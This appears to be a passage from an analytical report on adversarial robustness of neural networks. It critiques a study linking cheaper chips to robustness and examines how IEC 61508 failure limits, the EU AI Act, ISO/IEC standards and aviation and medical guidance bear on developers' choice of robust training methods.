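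Capsule networks, another candidate, use groups of units to represent the parts of an object and how those parts fit together. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst reported that one capsule network resisted white-box attacks much better than an ordinary convolutional network. The next year, in work that Hooker cites, Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google showed that existing chips and software ran capsule networks inefficiently. But other researchers soon found attacks that fooled capsule networks too, so it is unclear whether the field missed a good defence.

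### Do cheaper chips produce more robust models?

*A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cheaper chips produce more robust models. If so, vendors could lose money when customers start to care about robustness. The claim about low-precision hardware in Meyers's thesis is based on the same paper's experiment.

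The team used a $1,000 research grant from Google to rent three kinds of Nvidia graphics processor from Google's cloud service. Nvidia markets the V100 and P100 for training and the L4 only for making predictions.

| Chip | Rental price per hour | Power | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $2.55 | 250 watts | 900 GB per second |
| P100 | $1.60 | 250 watts | 732 GB per second |
| L4 | $0.81 | 72 watts | 300 GB per second |

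On each chip, they trained one type of network on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of chip and dataset, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. In each trial they attacked 100 pictures the network had not trained on, using the one-step attack from the panda example.

They analysed the results with a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here, survival time is how long an attack has to run before the model makes a mistake. The method assumes that each factor stretches or shrinks this time:

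$$S(t) = S_0\!\left(\frac{t}{\varphi}\right), \qquad \varphi = \exp(\theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n)$$

S(t) is the probability that the model has not yet failed at time t, and S₀ is the same probability under baseline conditions. The x values describe the trial, including the chip, the attack size and the prediction time. Each θ is the estimated effect of one of these factors. If φ is 1.2, the model lasts 20% longer.

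Models trained on the L4 lasted about 20% longer than those trained on the V100, while models trained on the P100 failed sooner. Meyers and colleagues write that the L4 costs 75% less than the V100, but the saving is 68% by the hourly prices in the table. The saving on a complete training run would be smaller because the L4 is slower.

The attacks cut accuracy to chance on all three datasets, which is 10% for the digits and CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy hardly differed between the chips. A developer who wants protection gains little from a model that lasts 20% longer before it fails completely.

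Survival time also depends on how fast the attack runs, and the L4 has a third of the V100's memory bandwidth. The statistical model includes prediction time to account for this. But an attacker who has a copy of the network can run it on a faster chip and remove any protection that slow hardware provided.

The L4 may also have benefited from a defence called feature squeezing, which stores each pixel value with fewer bits. With four bits, a pixel can take only 16 values, spaced 17 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so rounding removes many small changes. Meyers and colleagues describe using this defence only on the L4. If they did not use it on the other two chips, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chip from the effect of the defence.

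The experiment gives better evidence about how much compute attacks need. Attacking a picture usually took less compute than training on one, and the attacks succeeded with only 100 pictures, while training needed many thousands. Vendors can therefore expect little extra revenue from attackers.

### Have vendors steered developers away from robust methods?

Nvidia's reported deals concern the supply and financing of hardware, and there is no sign that they include conditions about robustness. Nvidia does have ways to influence its customers, though. Martin describes how it uses its own money to turn demand from AI laboratories into sales, and EconoTimes puts its agreements with cloud companies and its data-centre leases at $102 billion. With this much money at stake, Nvidia could ask a laboratory to favour some training methods over others, or provide engineers to help with only some of them.

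Nobody seems to have published a contract, an internal document or a comparison of developers that shows a vendor discouraging a robust method, so the claim that vendors do this is untested. Vendors would also have little motive to do it, since they would lose revenue only if developers reacted very strongly to higher costs.

Researchers could test the claim by checking whether laboratories changed their training methods after a chip maker invested in them. They could also compare companies that buy Nvidia's chips with Google, which trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself. If pressure from vendors discourages robust methods, Google should use them more. However, Google may also pay less for compute because it avoids Nvidia's profit margin, which would encourage robust methods even if vendors put no pressure on its rivals. Researchers would also need to know how each company trains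 its models, and most leading developers keep those details secret.

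## Do safety standards change which methods developers choose?

Regulators could require robust methods even where the market gives developers no reason to use them, but few have tried. Most current rules require developers to test their systems and keep records, but let them choose the method. Engineers who must meet strict failure limits can often do so by adding a simple backup or by keeping machine learning out of the safety function. Either may be easier than making the network more robust.

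### How a functional-safety standard works

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep equipment safe. It applies to safety functions, actions that each prevent a particular accident. An overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the function, decide what rate is tolerable, and calculate how much the function must reduce the risk. If a fatal accident would otherwise happen about once in 10 years, a function that reduces the risk 80-fold lowers the rate to about once in 800 years.

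The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, from 1 (the least strict) to 4. Each level limits dangerous failures, and the unit of that limit depends on how often the safety function has to act.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if it acts at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
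| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A formula that King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, takes from a textbook shows why there are two units. Suppose a safety function breaks down λ times a year, engineers check it every T years, and D dangerous situations arise each year. The number of accidents per year is

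$$H = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-DT/2}\right)$$

If a safety function breaks down once in 25 years and is checked yearly, a dangerous situation that arises once in ten years leads to an accident about once in 500 years. With 100 dangerous situations a year, the accident rate rises almost to the breakdown rate, λ, of once in 25 years, and can't go higher. Only the breakdown rate matters at that point, so engineers count failures per hour. A network that detects pedestrians on the road runs continuously, so the hourly limits would apply to it.

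The formula describes hardware that breaks and stays broken until someone repairs it. A neural network doesn't wear out, and normally gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same input. IEC uses the term "systematic failures" for faults that people build into a system. It cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which 44% of the primary causes lay in the specification and another 15% in design and implementation. Meeting a numerical limit is therefore not enough to conform to the standard, which also lists techniques for each stage of software development, as the University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) explains. The current edition dates from 2010, before adversarial training of neural networks existed, and a revision was still in draft in 2025, according to CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-5* (2025).

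IEC 61508 is not itself a law, but IEC notes that safety regulators use such standards to judge what is reasonable.

### Conflicting versions of the limits

Meyers argues that a machine learning model should be as safe as a toaster, a car's brakes or an aircraft's guidance system, and takes the limits on failure rates from the standard IEC 61508. The thesis gives these limits in failures per year, but its numbers match the standard's hourly bands. A year has 8,760 hours, so the thesis's limits are 8,760 times too strict.

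The thesis also labels the four bands as risk classes, from "unacceptable" to "acceptable", but a SIL 1 function is acceptable where it reduces the risk enough. The labels seem to come from a separate table on accident risk, which IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) presents only as an example.

Meyers and colleagues put the maximum failure rate between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵, without a unit. If they mean failures per second, the first figure equals 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within SIL 4. The second equals 3.6 × 10⁻¹² per hour. That is about 280 times lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lowest rate anyone may claim for a continuously operating system according to HSE's *Control systems*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator. (HSE's guide also differs from the standard in one place. It gives 10⁻⁶ as the lowest failure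 probability per demand, where the standard's table has 10⁻⁵.)

### Why test accuracy can't show that a model is safe enough

The correct limits are still far beyond what an ordinary test set can demonstrate. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without an error. If its true error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the rate that makes this probability 5%:

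$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer needs about 3 million error-free tests to show that a model errs less than once in a million inputs. A single error raises the number to about 4.7 million. Even with no errors, the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 could only show an error rate below 3 in 10,000, and the best ordinary model gets about 50 of them wrong.

Showing that a system meets the hourly limits takes even longer. It would have to run without a dangerous failure for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, for SIL 1 and for 34,000 years for SIL 4. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night could finish the SIL 1 test in under two weeks, but would need 34 years for SIL 4. Meyers and colleagues point out that the developer would have to repeat the test after every change to the model.

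Functions that rarely act need far fewer tests, since 30 error-free tests are enough for the SIL 1 limit and 3,000 for SIL 3. But the tests have to resemble real emergencies, and there may be few recordings of events that happen less than once a year.

### Estimating failure rates from attacks

Meyers proposes using attacks to find a model's failures quickly. The thesis surveys five years of attacks and defences, treating the failure rate under attack as an upper limit on the failure rate in real use. It concludes that no known model is safe by international standards.

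The reasoning is that an attack searches for the most harmful way to disturb a picture, so a model that still works under attack should also work when dust, lens flare or a faulty sensor disturbs the picture. A developer could then test a model with a hundred pictures altered by an attack instead of millions of ordinary ones.

The failure rate on attacked inputs can be higher than the real one, because attacked inputs are not a sample of real inputs. Dust is not optimized to increase the model's loss, so a model that fails on most attacked pictures may fail on very few dusty ones. The attacked failure rate can also be too low, so it is not a true upper limit. The attacks in the survey mostly made small changes, whereas fog or an overturned lorry can change a picture far more, and a stronger attack might have found more errors.

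The survey also divides errors by computing time to get a failure rate under attack of roughly 100 per second for CIFAR-10. On a processor twice as fast, the same network would make twice as many errors per second and look twice as dangerous. IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour of operation, and a wrong label isn't always dangerous. For example, a car that tracks a cyclist across many frames may recover from one misread frame.

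Meyers's conclusion is too strong as a statement about every possible use. The sample-size arithmetic supports the narrower conclusion that ordinary benchmark tests cannot show that a vision model by itself meets the hourly limits. Developers can still use attacks to reject a weak model early with little effort, as the thesis also suggests.

### Strict limits can favour the ordinary model

A failure limit doesn't automatically push developers towards robust methods, because errors on ordinary inputs count too. Imagine a safety function that rarely acts and depends on one picture, and suppose that every wrong answer is dangerous. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails on 0.5% of ordinary pictures and, by assumption, on every attacked one. The most robust model fails on 6.4% of ordinary pictures and 24.7% of attacked ones. If a share p of the pictures comes from attackers, the failure rates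 are

$$\text{ordinary: } 0.005 + 0.995\,p \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } 0.064 + 0.183\,p$$

SIL 1 allows fewer than one failure in 10 demands. The ordinary model meets this limit if attackers supply less than 9.5% of the pictures, and the robust model if they supply less than 19.7%. Between those two shares, only the robust model passes. SIL 2 allows fewer than one failure in 100 demands. The ordinary model passes if attackers supply less than 0.5% of the pictures, but the robust model fails even without attacks.

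Real safety functions don't classify small images, but the same conflict arises wherever adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. A regulator who wants robustness would have to set a separate limit for attacked inputs.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

EU law sets robustness requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

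The article does not name a training method or set a minimum score. It allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the Commission's science service, concluded that a system can meet the cybersecurity requirement through measures outside the model, even though current ways of securing models are limited. It added that this may not always work, and that some high-risk systems built on emerging techniques may be unable to comply. The law could then strongly affect which methods developers choose, because it would keep those systems off the market.

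None of this binds developers yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements. If a developer follows one, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding duty. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for writing the standards. They could matter more than the article itself, because they could specify which attacks to run and what counts as a pass.

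Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the largest general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. This is closer to requiring robustness, but it too lets developers choose which defence to use.

### Technical standards and guidance

ISO/IEC 24029 directly addresses the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) describes statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to prove that a network's output stays the same, or within set limits, across a range of inputs. Part 2 comes closest to requiring a particular method, but that method is for checking networks rather than training them, and the standard sets no minimum result.

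TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives engineers advice on using AI under IEC 61508 but sets no requirements. Its subjects include supervising an AI component, switching to another system when it fails, and robustness techniques, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from the German commission for occupational safety standards, praises the report as a source of information but notes that deep learning systems are too complex to describe in full and therefore hard to evaluate. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine learning components in safety-critical applications. TS 22440, a more formal follow-up to TR 5469, was still in draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on its worked examples.

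ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional-safety standard. Manufacturers who claim conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 must set safety requirements for the AI system and produce evidence that it meets them.

Aviation has some of the strictest failure limits, with fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour for large aircraft. In 2024 EASA, the European aviation regulator, updated its guidance on machine learning. Applicants should show that a trained model behaves stably when its inputs change slightly and that it performs well on new data, but they can choose how. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices. Manufacturers should consider threats including data poisoning and evasion, but they can also choose how to defend against them.

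NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations is voluntary and only describes the options.

| Document | Required method | Required test result | Required process or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Software techniques for each level | Failure limit for each level | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15 | None | "Appropriate" level, no number | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing | No number | Yes |
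| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal verification | No minimum | Yes, to conform |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | None | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None | Targets that the developer sets | Yes, to conform |
| EASA guidance | None | Evidence of stability | Yes, as guidance |
| FDA draft guidance | None | Evidence of performance | Yes, as guidance |
| NIST taxonomy | None | None | None |

### Backups, narrower uses and no machine learning

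A developer who has to meet a failure limit can often do so without changing the model. King describes an oil and gas plant where a safety function must release gas before a drum bursts. The drum also has two mechanical relief devices, each of which fails about once in 100 times, and King applies a further factor of 0.2. The plant's target is one accident in a million years, so the permitted breakdown rate λ of the safety function follows from

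$$\lambda \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 10^{-6} \text{ per year}$$

This gives one breakdown in 20 years, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the SIL 1 range. Without the later safeguards, the function would have to fail fewer than about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, a lower rate than HSE allows anyone to claim. King adds that a SIL 2 function would cost more to design, install and maintain, so the plant has no reason to exceed SIL 1.

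The same reasoning weakens the case for robust training. If a mechanical stop fails once in every 100 uses, a system that combines it with a neural network fails dangerously in at most 1% of emergencies, even if an attacker fools the network every time. By itself, the most robust CIFAR-10 model fails on almost a quarter of attacked pictures.

Such calculations hold only if the safeguards fail independently. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* (2025) warns that shared causes of failure raise the accident rate. A second neural network is a poor backup because the same adversarial example often fools both. HSE recommends simple and diverse technology, such as relief valves. It has less confidence in operators and assumes they typically fail to respond correctly one time in ten.

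The survey in Meyers's thesis leaves out separate detectors, on the grounds that each component must meet the standard by itself. IEC's overview, however, describes a SIL as a property of a safety function and says that engineers should take other risk-reduction measures into account when setting it. On this reading, the standard allows developers to use a fragile network if something else prevents the accident.

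Mercedes-Benz built backups into its Drive Pilot system and restricted where and when it could drive. The system, which received German approval in 2021, could take over only on certain motorways, in heavy traffic and at up to 60 km/h. It used radar and lidar (laser distance measurement) as well as cameras, and had duplicate steering and braking systems.

Some standards discourage engineers from using AI at all. IEC 61508 does not recommend it above SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. The entry in the 2010 edition concerns AI that corrects faults, although engineers often apply it more widely. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to a European standard for rail software that would acknowledge AI's potential in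 areas that are not safety-critical and give examples. Under rules like these, a rail company has little reason to pay for adversarial training, because the network never controls anything dangerous.

### Have rules changed anyone's choice?

There seems to be no public example of a regulator approving a product because its developer used adversarial training or randomised smoothing. Companies also have not published accounts of adopting either method to satisfy a rule.

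The best evidence that safety standards influence developers' methods comes from work on verifying neural networks for aviation. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that proves statements about neural networks, and tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft hardware, but nobody could certify them without knowing how they would behave in every situation. In 2023 EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace published a joint study of formal verification on a network that predicts how long a mechanical bearing will last. In both cases, the prospect of certification gave engineers a reason to study formal verification, but neither project produced an approved aircraft system that depends on a verified network.

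Medical regulation has had less visible effect on robustness. The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by 2025, most of them for reading scans. It considers evidence about each device's performance and intended use, which often includes a doctor checking the result. If it had applied Meyers's version of the failure limits to each model, it could have approved almost none of them.

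Certificates can also be misleading. Nvidia, for example, has obtained functional-safety assessments for its automotive operating system and development processes. These are useful to a carmaker, but they don't show that a network running on the system resists adversarial examples. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems* (Perez Cerrolaza, 2023) surveys methods for industry and transport. It finds a large, fragmented literature, with challenges to solve before such systems can fully adopt AI.

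Procurement could have a faster effect, since a public buyer can write a robustness test into a contract without waiting for a new law. So far, procurement conditions have been general. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires US agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, but doesn't specify which attacks to test against or prescribe a robust training method. The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers closely follow the AI Act.

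Rules may still change what developers know, since many of the developers Mink and colleagues interviewed had learned only what they were required to. Article 15 mentions adversarial examples, so a compliance officer who reads it may ask developers about them. Researchers could measure this effect by surveying providers of high-risk systems before and after December 2027 and comparing them with developers whose products the rules don't cover.

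### Do vague duties only produce paperwork?

Critics of duties like Article 15 argue that a developer can satisfy them through documentation alone. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no checks on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. A model that failed under every attack could pass both checks if the provider recorded the results. The provider would still have to argue that this level of robustness was appropriate, but for most Annex III uses, providers assess their own systems.

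Unclear terms make the problem worse. OwnYourAI's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises a legal analysis that finds that the Act uses "robustness" and "cybersecurity" inconsistently. The analysis suggests using "cybersecurity" for resistance to attackers and "robustness" for resistance to accidental errors. A developer who reads only the Act's paragraph on robustness could therefore prepare for noisy sensors and overlook adversarial examples.

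Supporters of flexible rules can point to published defences that stronger attacks later broke. If a law had required one of these defences, companies would have had to keep paying for it until legislators changed the law. Flexible wording also lets a developer choose a mechanical stop where it protects people better than a robust network.

Records have some value in themselves because an inspector or a court can compare them with what happened. A provider that breaks its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions for use to describe the tested level of robustness, which could help buyers who would otherwise see only standard accuracy.

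A rule can require a result without specifying the method. A harmonised standard could require providers to report accuracy under current attacks, have outsiders run those attacks, and update them as new ones appear. Developers could then use adversarial training, a separate classifier or a backup system, but they could no longer pass by documenting a weak test.
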